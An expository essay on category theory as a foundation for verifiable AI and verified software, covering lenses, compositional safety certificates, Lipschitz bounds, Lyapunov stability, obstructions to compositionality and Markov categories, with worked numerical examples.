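# Category theory as a foundation for verifiable AI and verified software

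## What category theory is and why it is proposed for verifiable AI

Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how things combine. It describes a subject in terms of objects and the arrows between them, and derives results from how the arrows join end to end. The arrows can be functions, programs, proofs or electrical circuits. Some mathematicians and computer scientists now propose category theory as a foundation for verifiable AI, meaning AI systems that can be proved to meet a precise specification.

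Engineers would like to verify a large system by checking its parts, because the whole can have too many states to check. Suppose a control system has ten components and each can be in any of 100 states. The whole can then be in 10²⁰ states, and a program that checks a billion of them per second would need about 3,000 years. The ten components taken separately have only 1,000 states in total. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) starts from this difficulty and adds that a component rarely behaves well in every environment, so whoever checks it must assume something about the inputs it will receive from the others.

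*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) sets out the inference for a neural network N embedded in a larger system W(S(N)). To show that the whole has a safety property Φ, one chooses a property ψ for the network alone and proves two statements:

ψ(N), and for every f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f))).

Proving ψ(N) requires only the network. The other statement does not involve the network's weights, so it still holds after retraining, provided the new network also satisfies ψ. This is ordinary logic, not category theory, and much of the difficulty is finding a suitable ψ. Category theory becomes attractive when a system has many parts that can be wired together in many ways, and one wants a single rule that covers every wiring instead of a separate argument for each.

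Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane introduced categories in the 1940s for use in algebraic topology. Joachim Lambek later connected them with logic and typed programming languages, and Joseph Goguen used them to build large software specifications from small ones. The field now called applied category theory took shape more recently. *What is Applied Category Theory?* (2018) lists two workshops from that year, one in Leiden and one at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Fong and Spivak's *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018) introduces the subject to readers without a background in it.

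### Categories, functors and diagrams

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. If f is an arrow from A to B and g is an arrow from B to C, they have a composite arrow from A to C, written g ∘ f and read "g after f". Composition is associative, so h ∘ (g ∘ f) = (h ∘ g) ∘ f. Every object has an identity arrow, and composing it with another arrow leaves that arrow unchanged. In programming, the objects can be data types and the arrows functions from one type to another, as long as the functions always terminate and have no side effects. The identity on a type is the function that returns its input.

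A functor F is a translation from one category to another. It maps objects to objects and arrows to arrows, it maps identities to identities, and it satisfies

F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f).

The list construction is a functor from types to types. It maps the type of numbers to the type of lists of numbers, and it maps a function f to the function that applies f to every element of a list. Here the equation means that applying f to every element and then g to every element of the result gives the same list as applying "g after f" to every element. A compiler can therefore replace two passes over a list with one.

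Two functors F and G between the same categories can themselves be related. A natural transformation α from F to G is a choice, for every object X, of an arrow α_X from F(X) to G(X), such that for every arrow f from X to Y

α_Y ∘ F(f) = G(f) ∘ α_X.

For example, F can be the list functor and G the functor that programmers call Maybe, which adds one extra value, "nothing", to each type. The function that returns the first element of a list, or "nothing" if the list is empty, is then a natural transformation from F to G. Taking the first element and then applying f gives the same result as applying f to every element and then taking the first.

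Maybe is also the simplest useful monad. A monad is a functor M from a category to itself with two natural transformations: η, from X to M(X), which wraps a plain value, and μ, from M(M(X)) to M(X), which flattens two layers of wrapping into one. Wrapping and then flattening must change nothing, and with three layers the order of flattening must not matter. Monads are used to chain steps that have an effect, which for Maybe is failure. Suppose f looks up a customer and may find nobody, while g looks up that customer's telephone number and may find none. They cannot be composed directly, because f returns a Maybe value and g takes a plain one. The monad lets us compose them as μ ∘ M(g) ∘ f, which returns "nothing" if either lookup fails. With probability distributions in place of Maybe, the same formula chains random steps. Monads can also describe symmetries. *Categorical Deep Learning is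 an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024) uses a monad that pairs each data point with an element of a group, such as a translation or rotation, and builds an account of neural networks on it.

So far arrows join only in sequence. A monoidal category has a second operation, ⊗, that puts objects and arrows side by side, and a unit object that stands for "no wire". For functions, f ⊗ h takes a pair of inputs and returns the pair of outputs. The two ways of combining must agree with each other:

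(g ∘ f) ⊗ (k ∘ h) = (g ⊗ k) ∘ (f ⊗ h).

Running two pipelines side by side is thus the same as running both first stages and then both second stages. A string diagram draws each arrow as a box and each object as a wire, with sequential steps running from left to right and parallel parts one above the other, so both sides of this equation are the same picture. Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues (2024) stress in *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* that these diagrams are a formal syntax, in which each diagram stands for an exact expression and can be used to calculate.

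### Lenses

A lens is a pair of maps, one forward and one back. Cruttwell and colleagues define a lens from (A, A′) to (B, B′) as a map get from A to B and a map put from A × B′ to A′. In programming, A′ is usually A, and B′ is B. *Functor is to Lens as Applicative is to Biplate* (2011) works through the standard example, a field of a record. For the telephone number in an address-book entry, get reads the number, and put takes an entry and a new number and returns the entry with the number replaced.

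Suppose now that one lens leads from a customer record to the address inside it, and another from an address to its postcode. Writing the first pair as get₁ and put₁ and the second as get₂ and put₂, the composite lens is

get(a) = get₂(get₁(a))

put(a, c) = put₁(a, put₂(get₁(a), c)).

Changing the postcode in a customer record involves reading the address from the record, writing the new postcode into the address, and writing the altered address back into the record. The backward map therefore needs a value that the forward map has already computed. Training a neural network has the same structure, with predictions passing forward and corrections passing back. So does a machine that shows an output and changes its state in response to an input, which is why lenses appear in work on both.

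Programmers usually want a lens to obey two laws. PutGet, get(put(a, b)) = b, requires that reading after writing returns the value written. GetPut, put(a, get(a)) = a, requires that writing back a value just read changes nothing. The laws are independent. *Categories of tagged lenses* (2026) describes a lens that counts its own updates. It satisfies PutGet because get returns only the value and not the counter, but it breaks GetPut because writing back an unchanged value still raises the count.

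Fong and Johnson (2019), in *Lenses and Learners*, note that each law survives composition separately. For PutGet the check takes one line:

get₂(get₁(put₁(a, put₂(get₁(a), c)))) = get₂(put₂(get₁(a), c)) = c.

The first step uses the law for the outer lens and the second uses it for the inner one. So a programmer who has checked the law for twenty small lenses knows that it holds for any chain of them, without checking the chain itself. Advocates of category theory hope to get this kind of result for much larger systems.

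### Facts about parts and facts about wholes

A semantics assigns a mathematical meaning to each program or diagram. If the assignment is a functor F, then F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f), and one can compute the meaning of a whole from the meanings of its parts. Fong and Spivak give the example of signal flow graphs, diagrams whose wires carry numbers and whose boxes copy, add, discard or multiply them. The meaning of a graph is a matrix. In one of their graphs, the inputs x and y yield the outputs 15x and 3x + 21y. One can find these outputs by tracing every path from each input to each output and adding up the contributions, or by writing a small matrix for each box, multiplying the matrices of boxes in sequence, and placing those of parallel boxes as blocks along a diagonal. The matrix method is much faster for large graphs. By a stronger theorem, a short list of rewriting rules for the diagrams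 is enough to turn any graph into any other with the same matrix, so one can prove two graphs equivalent using only diagrams.

A functor reduces the whole to its parts, but we can infer that the whole shares a property of its parts only if composition preserves that property. For example, if a larger input never yields a smaller output in any part, the same is true of the whole, however many parts there are, because composing order-preserving functions gives an order-preserving function. Composition fails to preserve many other properties that matter for safety.

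Fong and Spivak call the failures "generative effects", and their first example is close to a real safety question. An official wants to know whether a disease can pass from an infected person to a vulnerable one. The records of one local authority link the infected person to a third, and those of another link the third person to the vulnerable one. Each set of records taken alone gives the answer no. Joined, they give yes. With Φ for the official's question, ∨ for joining, and false counting as less than true, all one can prove is

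Φ(A) ∨ Φ(B) ≤ Φ(A ∨ B).

The whole can be more dangerous than the answers from its parts indicate. The only remedy is to observe more in each part, in this case the links to the third person.

Error bounds behave better, though still not perfectly. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if K is the smallest number such that the distance between f(u) and f(v) is never more than K times the distance between u and v. If the constant of a network is 20 and noise moves the input by at most 0.01, the output moves by at most 0.2, and if the output would have to move further than that to cross a decision threshold, no such noise can change the decision. For composites, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the rule

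Lip(g ∘ f) ≤ Lip(g) · Lip(f).

The proof is short: f stretches a distance by at most Lip(f), and g stretches the result by at most Lip(g).

The inequality cannot be replaced by an equation. Let f(x) = max(x, 0), a function that many neural networks apply between their layers, and let g(y) = max(−y, 0). Each has constant 1, so the product of their constants is 1. But f never outputs a negative number, and g is zero on all other numbers, so applying f and then g always gives zero. The composite therefore has constant 0. The product is larger because it combines the worst cases of f and g, which cannot occur together here.

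A compositional rule is exact if the true values for the parts yield the true value for the whole, as with the matrix rule for signal flow graphs. A rule is merely sound if it yields a claim about the whole that is certain to hold but may be weaker than the truth. The Lipschitz rule is merely sound, so someone who relies on it may fail to certify a safe system but will never certify an unsafe one. The official's rule for combining answers from separate records is unsound, because it can give false assurance.

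The bound on the whole network becomes looser with depth because the overestimates for each layer multiply. If each of 50 layers contributes a factor 10 per cent too large, the product is about 117 times too large. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) nonetheless describes this product as arguably the most popular bound for large networks, because it is easy to compute, and says its main defect is that it is too conservative. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) presents a tighter method that still works layer by layer. It passes along matrices that record how neighbouring layers interact, together with the region that the signals can reach, and so uses some of the information that a single number omits. As with the disease records, the remedy is to pass more information between the parts.

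These bounds can also be described categorically. The arrows are pairs (f, K), where K is any valid bound for f, not necessarily the best one, and they compose by composing the functions and multiplying the bounds. This gives a category, and the map from (f, K) to K is a functor, so the bound recorded for a composite is exactly the product of the bounds recorded for its parts. But the bound on the whole is just as loose as before. A theorem that certificates compose exactly can therefore be true even when an engineer can learn almost nothing about the system from them.

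### Verified software and proof assistants

Verified software is software with a machine-checked proof that it meets a stated specification. The proof covers every input the specification allows, while testing covers only the inputs tried. The proof is checked by a program called a proof assistant, of which Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean and Isabelle are the best known. A person writes the proof, often with considerable automatic help, and a small trusted core of the assistant checks every step against a few rules of logic, so an error elsewhere in the assistant cannot let a false theorem through. Engineers have verified substantial programs this way, including the seL4 operating system kernel.

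*Unifying Semantic Foundations for Automated Verification Tools in Isabelle/UTP* (2019) models program variables as lenses, takes the get and put laws as axioms, and proves that every field of a record satisfies them. Anything proved from these axioms therefore holds for every variable modeled this way.

A proof of this kind guarantees only what its specification states. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns the empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the elements of the input. Sorting is easy to specify, but nobody has a comparably complete specification for "drives safely" or "gives harmless advice".

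A theorem may be about a mathematical model of a system, the program that implements the model, or the deployed system with its hardware, sensors and users. A proof about the model carries over to the program only if somebody shows that the program matches the model, and to the deployed system only if the assumptions about the surroundings hold. Composition does not establish either condition. To assess a claimed guarantee, a reader therefore needs to know exactly what it covers, which of these objects it is about, and whether category theory was needed to get it.

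### Three claims and an objection

People make three different claims for category theory in this field, and evidence for one does little to support the others. The most modest claim is that it provides a common language. Fong and Spivak hope that it will build rigorous bridges between distant fields. *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (Crescenzi, 2024) calls it a "lingua franca" that could bring order to machine learning, where researchers still find most designs by trial and error. *Compositional Models for Complex Systems* (Breiner, Sriram and Subrahmanian, 2019), a NIST chapter, recommends that engineers use it to organise requirements at different scales and to fit AI models into a process that people already run.

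A bolder claim is that category theory is a design method. Gavranović and colleagues, from the start-up Symbolica, Google DeepMind and two universities, want one theory that connects the constraints a neural network should satisfy with the code that implements it. Cruttwell and colleagues argue that researchers can build a new learning process by plugging lenses together. Category theory could succeed as a language without succeeding as a design method, because a notation that describes every existing network may not help anyone design a better one.

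The claim most relevant to safety is that category theory provides guarantees. Capucci and Myers give mathematical rules under which certified components, joined by a certified wiring, form a certified whole. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which runs the Safeguarded AI programme, funded their work. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a working paper, defines an operation that, under stated conditions, merges certificates for two sub-agents into one for the pair. Many people outside category theory also want such results. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists methods for building systems from smaller verified components as a research direction.

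Sceptics reply that category theory restates what people already know. Stöger (2021), in a review of *An Invitation to Applied Category Theory*, recalls that category theory originally met with scepticism and was half-jokingly called "abstract nonsense". The advocates' own papers lend the sceptics some support. Fong and Johnson, both category theorists, remark that their paper contains "very little explicit use of category theory". Gavranović and colleagues defend their framework partly by showing that it recovers constraints researchers had already derived from group theory. Cruttwell and colleagues report that their lens-based software matches the accuracy of an equivalent model in Keras, a standard deep learning library, which is good evidence that the software is correct but not that it is better. The Lipschitz rule also does not require category theory.

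The advocates' best answer is that one proof can cover several kinds of system. Capucci and Myers acknowledge that others had studied assume-guarantee reasoning for simple state machines without category theory. They add a single argument that covers those machines, partially observed random processes, and systems of differential equations, along with a new formulation for the last of these. Category theory is worth using if such a proof replaces several separate ones or covers a kind of system that nobody had a rule for. It would not follow that real systems become easier to check, and Capucci and Myers leave practical implementations to future work.

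## Theorems on combining safe components into safe systems

An open system takes inputs from its surroundings and sends outputs back. Every component of a larger machine is an open system, because at least some of its inputs come from other components. In April 2026, Capucci and Myers published composition rules in which both the components and the wiring between them are lenses.

### Machines and wirings as lenses

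The simplest kind of open system is a Moore machine. It has a set S of states, a set I of inputs, a set O of outputs, and two functions:

update: S × I → S

view: S → O

At each clock tick, the machine in state s outputs view(s), receives an input i, and moves to the state update(s, i). For example, a thermostat's state is "on" or "off". Its input is the room temperature, and it outputs its state to the heater. The update function returns "on" below 18 degrees, "off" above 22, and the old state in between.

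A Moore machine is a lens from (S, S) to (O, I), with view as its get map and update as its put map. It need not obey the PutGet and GetPut laws. For instance, the thermostat cannot obey PutGet because its inputs are temperatures and its outputs are not.

A wiring is also a lens, though it has no state. Suppose we connect the thermostat to a room, modeled as a machine whose inputs are the heater signal and the outdoor temperature and whose output is the indoor temperature. The wiring must say what an outside observer sees, which here is the indoor temperature. It must also say what each component receives: the indoor temperature for the thermostat, and the heater signal and outdoor temperature for the room. In general, let O and I stand for the outputs and inputs of all the components together, and O′ and I′ for those of the whole. A wiring then consists of two functions:

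show: O → O′

route: O × I′ → I

These form a lens from (O, I) to (O′, I′). The components placed side by side form a single machine, whose state lists the states of all of them, and this machine is a lens from (S, S) to (O, I). It ends where the wiring begins, so the two lenses compose, and the usual formula for composing lenses gives

view′(s) = show(view(s))

update′(s, a) = update(s, route(view(s), a)).

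At each tick, all the components emit their outputs, the wiring turns these and the outside input *a* into an input for each component, and all the components update at once. The result is also a Moore machine, so it can serve as a component of a larger system.

Capucci and Myers credit David Spivak, Christina Vasilakopoulou and their collaborators with this way of treating machines. In their own, more general definition, the update function may return a set of possible next states, a probability distribution over them, or a velocity, which gives differential equations. The available inputs may also depend on the current output.

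### Certificates for components and for wirings

To certify a component, Capucci and Myers choose a predicate φ that picks out the safe states, an assumption α about the inputs, and a guarantee γ about the outputs. They then require two implications:

φ(s) and α(i) imply φ(update(s, i))

φ(s) implies γ(view(s)).

If the component starts in a safe state and every input satisfies α, then by induction on the ticks it stays in safe states and every output satisfies γ. After a single input violates α, there is no further guarantee that the states are safe or that the outputs satisfy γ.

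The wiring needs a certificate too. Let α now say that every component's assumption holds, let γ say that every component's guarantee holds, and write α′ and γ′ for the assumption and guarantee of the whole. The requirements are

γ(o) and α′(a) imply α(route(o, a))

γ(o) implies γ′(show(o)).

By the composition theorem, the whole system is certified if every component has a certificate and the wiring has a matching one. The system's safe-state predicate is "every component is in a safe state". To prove this, suppose every component is in a safe state and the outside input satisfies α′. The components' outputs then satisfy γ, so by the wiring's certificate the inputs that reach the components satisfy α, and each component moves to a safe state. The system's output satisfies γ′, also because the components' outputs satisfy γ.

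This argument also holds in a feedback loop, where each of two components is safe only if the other behaves. It isn't circular because the output of a Moore machine depends on its current state, not its current input. The states at one tick determine the outputs, the outputs determine the inputs, and the inputs determine the states at the next tick. The argument would fail if the components' outputs responded instantly to their inputs.

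The wiring check does not involve the states or the update functions, so an engineer who replaces a component only has to recheck the new one, as with a retrained network. None of this requires category theory. Capucci and Myers attribute assume-guarantee reasoning to Amir Pnueli, who published it in 1985, and cite treatments of Moore machines from 1994 and 2002.

Their own observation is that the implications have almost the same form as the update and view functions. Consider the category whose objects are sets with a chosen predicate, and whose arrows are the functions that send every element satisfying one predicate to an element satisfying the other. A certified Moore machine is a Moore machine in this category, and a certified wiring is a lens in it, so the composition theorem is the fact that lenses compose. For ordinary machines, this argument is longer than the five-line proof, but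 it is useful for other kinds of machine. To get a composition rule for another kind, one defines when a change of state is safe (for a machine with several possible next states, this could mean that all of them are safe) and checks some compatibility conditions. A general theorem then gives the composition rule, along with a rule for simulations.

### Two coupled components

A small example shows how much the composition rule can establish. Two identical components each move from state s on input i to the state 0.5s + i and output their state. A state is safe if |s| ≤ 1, the assumption is that |i| ≤ 0.5, and the guarantee is that the output has absolute value at most 1. Each component has a valid certificate, since |0.5s + i| ≤ 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

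Suppose now that each component's only input is the other's state multiplied by a number k. To certify this wiring, we must show that outputs of size at most 1 become inputs of size at most 0.5. This holds for k = 0.4, because 0.4 × 1 ≤ 0.5. We can therefore conclude, without analysing the behaviour of the pair, that both states stay between −1 and 1 forever.

With k = 0.6, an output of 1 becomes an input of 0.6, which violates the assumption, so the wiring has no certificate. The system is also unsafe. If both components start at 1, both move to 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, then to 1.21, and after 25 ticks they are above 10. The factor 1.1 is an eigenvalue of the coupled system, a number by which the system multiplies certain states at every tick. Because it is larger than 1, those states grow without limit. For equal positive gains, no sound rule could certify a larger k, since a certificate exists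 for every k up to 0.5 and the system diverges above 0.5.

The picture changes if the gains have opposite signs. Let component 1 receive 0.6s₂ and component 2 receive −0.6s₁. The wiring has no certificate, for the same reason as before, but now

(0.5s₁ + 0.6s₂)² + (0.5s₂ − 0.6s₁)² = 0.61(s₁² + s₂²).

The sum of squares shrinks at every tick, so a system that starts in the disc s₁² + s₂² ≤ 1 stays there, where both states are between −1 and 1. The system is therefore safe from any such start, but the rule gives no certificate of this. For opposite gains k and −k, the states decay to zero for every k below about 0.87, but the rule gives a certificate only up to 0.5.

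Choosing other bounds does not help. Suppose we allow component 1 an interval of width w₁ and component 2 an interval of width w₂. The next states of component 1 then fill an interval of width 0.5w₁ + 0.6w₂, which must fit inside the interval of width w₁, so w₁ ≥ 1.2w₂. By the same argument w₂ ≥ 1.2w₁, and both can hold only if the widths are zero. The rule is sound but incomplete, since it can only combine separate conditions on s₁ and s₂ and so cannot use the disc, where the range allowed for s₁ depends on s₂.

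The example also started with suitable bounds already chosen. In practice somebody has to find them, and the composition theorem doesn't help with that. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020), in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, study networks of coupled linear systems like this one, without category theory. They say that designing assumptions and guarantees is much harder than using given ones, especially for feedback loops, and they search for them with numerical optimisation.

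### Transferring a certificate along a simulation

Capucci and Myers prove a further rule, which concerns two models of the same component. Let σ be a function that sends each state of a detailed machine to a state of a coarser one, and suppose for simplicity that both have the same inputs and outputs. The function σ is a simulation if

view_coarse(σ(s)) = view(s)

update_coarse(σ(s), i) = σ(update(s, i)).

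If the coarse machine has a certificate with safe-state predicate φ, then the detailed machine has one with the same assumption and guarantee, and its safe states are the states s for which φ(σ(s)) holds. This holds because the coarse machine, given an input that satisfies the assumption, moves from σ(s) to another safe state, and by the update equation that state is σ of the detailed machine's next state.

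Suppose a detailed model of a motor tracks its speed and temperature, and a coarse model tracks only its speed. If temperature has no effect on speed, the function that drops the temperature is a simulation. A proof that the coarse motor never exceeds 3,000 revolutions per minute then applies to the detailed one. But if heat slows the motor even slightly, the update equation fails and the rule no longer applies. A program would have to match the model it implements just as exactly, and rounding errors alone can break the equation.

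### Stability and differential equations

Control engineers usually describe physical systems with differential equations, and the property they most often want is stability. An equilibrium is a state in which the system stays at rest. It is stable if for every distance ε there is a distance δ such that every trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it. Checking this directly would require solving the equation from every nearby starting point.

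Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to avoid that. For a system dx/dt = f(x), a Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state. V is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and never increases along a trajectory. One can check the last condition without solving the equation, because the rate of change of V at x is the derivative of V at x applied to f(x). If a Lyapunov function exists, the equilibrium is stable. For systems that move in ticks, the last condition becomes V(next state) ≤ V(state). In the example with gains 0.6 and −0.6, the function s₁² + s₂² is a Lyapunov function, and the disc is the set where it is at most 1.

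Ames, Moeller and Tabuada (2025), in *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I*, treat a Lyapunov function V as a map from the system to the simplest stable system, whose state is a number that never changes. An exact map of systems would keep V constant along every trajectory, so they require only an inequality, which lets V decrease. They list what a category must contain for Lyapunov's argument to work: an object that represents time, a state space with a notion of distance, and an ordered object in which to compare measurements. In any such category, a Lyapunov function implies stability. Under a further condition, the converse also holds, with V(x) defined as the greatest distance from the equilibrium that the trajectory from x reaches.

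This version of the theorem assumes the trajectories are known, in which case a Lyapunov function is unnecessary. Ames, Mattenet and Moeller (2025) remove this difficulty in *Categorical Lyapunov Stability II* by stating the condition on the law of motion, as Lyapunov did. The two papers extend his theorem to dynamical systems in other categories. For ordinary differential equations, they recover the classical result and so give engineers no new guarantee.

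Both papers concern a system on its own. To connect systems one must allow for inputs, and Capucci and Myers use a notion that Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989. Take the equilibrium to be 0. The system is input-to-state stable if there are functions κ₁, κ₂ and κ₃, all continuous, increasing, unbounded and zero at zero, such that

|x(t)| ≤ κ₁(κ₂(|x(0)|) · e⁻ᵗ) + κ₃(largest input).

The effect of the starting point dies away, and what remains is bounded in terms of the largest input. Again one can prove this without solving the equation, by finding a function φ that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere and satisfies

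rate of change of φ ≤ α(a) − κ(φ(x))

for every state x and input a. Here α measures the size of the input and κ is a function of the same kind as κ₁. (If the state space is unbounded, φ must also grow without limit.) Take the component dx/dt = −x + a with φ = x². The rate of change of φ is −2x² + 2ax, and since 2ax ≤ x² + a², it is at most a² − φ. So φ is a suitable function, with α(a) = a².

Capucci and Myers turn such functions into certificates by replacing implications with inequalities. The function φ takes the place of the safe-state predicate, and γ becomes a function of the output that never exceeds φ. For several components, the functions add up. A wiring now has a certificate if

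α(route(o, a)) ≤ α′(a) + κ(γ(o))

γ′(show(o)) ≤ γ(o),

where κ, which they call the slack, bounds how much the components disturb one another through the wiring. The slacks of successive wirings add. At the end there is one more check: r − κ(r) must still be an increasing, unbounded function of r, so that the components' own damping outweighs the disturbance.

If two of the components above each receive k times the other's state as input, the total squared input is k²(x₁² + x₂²), so the slack is κ(r) = k²r and the final check succeeds if k² < 1. This is the best possible result for equal gains, because the coupled system diverges when k > 1. With opposite gains k and −k, the coupled system is stable for every k, but the check still fails when k ≥ 1. Like the version with predicates, the numerical version of the rule therefore fails to verify some safe systems.

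Suppose component 1 feeds twice its state into component 2 and receives nothing back. This chain is stable, but the slack is 4r and the check fails. If we measure component 2 by x₂²/8 instead of x₂², the slack falls to r/2 and the check succeeds. So a certificate that is valid for a component may not work in the system, and whoever chooses it needs to know something about the neighbouring components. Capucci and Myers treat chains in general, following Sontag. When they write out the condition, they swap the assumptions of the two components. The result still holds, but a proof assistant would have rejected the mistake.

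This is the part of Capucci and Myers's paper closest to engineering practice, and it does not follow from their general theorem. They build the category of certified differential equations by hand and explain that the usual lens construction cannot accommodate the slack. The stability of chains was already known. The predicate certificates cover only safety, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, so they cannot express requirements such as "the lift eventually arrives". Capucci and Myers leave both such requirements and practical software to future work.

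### One framework for many kinds of system

The rules for composition and simulation both rest on a framework set out in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025). Category theorists had earlier described systems in two main ways. Some used operads, which are like categories except that an arrow can have several inputs, so one arrow can represent a wiring that joins several components into one. Others treated each system as an arrow from its inputs to its outputs. Libkind and Myers object that the usual forms of both descriptions show how systems join but leave out the maps between systems.

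Many of the things one wants to know about a system, including its simulations, are such maps. A trajectory is a map from a clock, which is a machine whose state is the number of ticks so far. A steady state is a map from a machine that never changes. Lyapunov functions are also maps if the defining equation is relaxed to an inequality.

Libkind and Myers therefore use a double category, which has two kinds of arrow between the same objects, and squares that relate them. The objects are interfaces, the inputs and outputs a system exposes. One kind of arrow is a wiring, the other is a map of interfaces, and a square means that the maps are compatible with the wirings. Given such a square, maps between components combine into a map between the systems built from them.

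Steady states illustrate this. The component with next state 0.5s + i is at rest when s = 0.5s + i, which means s = 2i. If we couple two of these components with k = 0.5, so that i₁ = 0.5s₂ and i₂ = 0.5s₁, the steady states of the coupled system are exactly the pairs with s₁ = s₂. We found them by solving each component separately and then matching the solutions along the wiring.

The framework covers systems that are joined in different ways. Machines and differential equations compose as lenses. Petri nets, which are diagrams of tokens that move between places, compose by gluing, and many physical models compose by sharing variables. Libkind and Myers give general constructions for each of these, so a theorem proved about a construction applies to a whole family of systems. The framework does not show that any of these systems is safe. It is intended for use in Myers's project in the Safeguarded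 AI programme, whose stated aim, quoted in *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez 2025), is to build auditable models of the environment in which an AI system operates. A certificate obtained in this way would be about such a model.

### Behaviour that the parts do not determine

Libkind and Myers acknowledge that one cannot always work out the full behaviour of a system from the behaviour of its components. Category theorists express this with lax functors, which replace the usual functor equation F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f) with only a comparison from F(g) ∘ F(f) to F(g ∘ f). Puca, Hadzihasanovic and colleagues (2023) explain in *Obstructions to Compositionality* that, for systems, this means facts about the parts yield facts about the whole, but perhaps not all of them. An oplax functor has the comparison in the other direction, so facts about the whole yield facts about the parts. If the comparison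 can be reversed, the facts about the parts and the facts about the whole determine each other.

Their example of a lax functor is reachability in a network. For the disease records, it was enough to record each part's links to the one shared person, but with several shared points this may not be enough. Suppose two computer networks share the machines p, q and r. The left-hand network has links from x to p and from q to r, and the right-hand one has links from p to q and from r to y. The administrator on the left reports which shared machines an intruder at x can reach, which is only p. The administrator on the right reports from which shared machines an intruder can reach y, which is only r. Someone combining the reports would conclude that y is safe from x. But in the joined network the intruder can go from x to p, q, r and then y, crossing between the networks three times. The reports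 would suffice if they also listed which shared machines can reach which others.

Adam and Dahleh (2019), in *Generativity and Interactional Effects*, find generative effects in cascading failures, like that in the disease records. In one of their models, a network node turns black when the number of its black neighbours reaches the node's threshold, and two systems combine by keeping the lower threshold at each node. A row of three nodes gives an example, with black meaning failed. In system A, every threshold is 1, so no node fails because none has a failed neighbour to begin with. In system B, the left-hand node has threshold 0 and the others have threshold 3, so only the left-hand node fails. In the combined system, the thresholds are 0, 1 and 1, so all three nodes fail in turn.

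Adam and Dahleh stress that whether a system has emergent behaviour depends on what one chooses to observe as well as on the system itself. Someone who recorded the thresholds as well as the failures would predict the collapse correctly. The coupled components with gains 0.6 and −0.6 also show emergence in this sense. *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022) interprets laxness as a sign of emergence, because the whole then has features that do not arise from placing features of the parts side by side. The disc is such a feature, since no pair of separate conditions on s₁ and s₂ describes it.

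It is harder to say what to do about these failures. Puca and colleagues define invariants that classify them. The invariants distinguish cases where the whole has features that no combination of parts accounts for from cases where different combinations of parts give the same result. But they add no information beyond what is already in the functor, and computing them requires already knowing how the whole behaves. *Algorithmic and Extremal Obstructions Through the Language of Cohomology* (2024) discusses the natural objection that detecting and measuring such failures has little practical use without general methods for fixing them. Adam and Dahleh do propose a repair, which attaches to each system an algebraic object that records what its hidden parts could contribute, then uses these objects to relate the whole to its parts. Their paper works this out for a simple case and only sketches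 the general solution.

A cruder remedy for the coupled pair is to treat the two components as a single machine, take the disc as its set of safe states, and verify it directly. The composition rule can then connect this machine to the rest of the system, though its check is larger than the others. If many components interact this strongly, the checks may grow so large that verifying the system in parts saves little work.

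## Theorems on models with probability and unknown risks

The examples in the previous section contained no randomness. A model of a machine in the world usually needs some because, for example, a sensor misreads one time in a thousand. The model must also cover risks that nobody can assign a probability to, such as an attacker's actions. Economists call such risks Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). A useful guarantee would have the form "whatever the attacker does, the probability of failure is at most one in a million". Proving this part by part requires a composition rule that handles chance and Knightian uncertainty together. The programme page for *Safeguarded AI*, run by the UK agency ARIA, lists representing different sources of uncertainty as a goal of its theory projects.

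### Random processes as arrows

Fritz (2019), in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels, conditional independence*, defines a Markov category, which is a monoidal category whose arrows behave like random processes. In the simplest example the objects are finite sets, and an arrow f from X to Y gives, for every input x, a probability f(y|x) for each output y. The composite adds up the probabilities of all routes from x to z:

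(g ∘ f)(z|x) = Σ_y g(z|y) f(y|x).

Placing two arrows side by side with ⊗ means running them independently.

Every object X also has an arrow copy_X from X to X ⊗ X, which duplicates a value, and an arrow discard_X from X to the unit object, which throws it away. Copying a value and discarding one of the copies must change nothing. And for every arrow f from X to Y,

discard_Y ∘ f = discard_X,

so if nobody uses the output of a process, one can delete the process from the diagram.

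Copying has no matching axiom, because random processes would violate it. If you flip a coin and copy the result, you get two heads or two tails, whereas flipping two coins can also give one of each. Fritz calls an arrow deterministic if copying its output is the same as copying its input and running the arrow on each copy. For finite sets, the deterministic arrows are exactly the ordinary functions.

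A joint distribution of X and Y is an arrow ψ with no input and two output wires. By discarding one output, we get the distribution of the other. X and Y are independent if

ψ = ψ_X ⊗ ψ_Y,

where ψ_X and ψ_Y are these separate distributions. In a diagram, this means that one box with two outputs equals two unconnected boxes. X and Y are independent given W if one can produce ψ by generating a value of W, copying it, and feeding the copies to two separate processes, one for X and one for Y.

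A mistake about independence can make a safety estimate badly wrong. Suppose one day in ten is foggy, and each of two cameras fails with probability 0.2 on a foggy day and never fails on other days. Suppose also that their failures are independent given the weather. Then both cameras fail with probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004. Each camera's overall failure probability is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so treating the failures as independent without accounting for the weather gives 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, which is ten times too small.

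Fritz proves several standard rules of conditional independence, and abstract versions of some theorems of statistics, by manipulating diagrams. The results are not new for finite sets, but each proof holds for Gaussian noise and for processes that unfold over time as well as for finite probability. Some of the proofs need further axioms. For example, one rule of conditional independence requires conditional distributions to exist, and they may not for general measurable spaces. The basic axioms are also weak enough to admit things that are not probabilities, including matrices with negative entries. Fritz expects some of the definitions to change.

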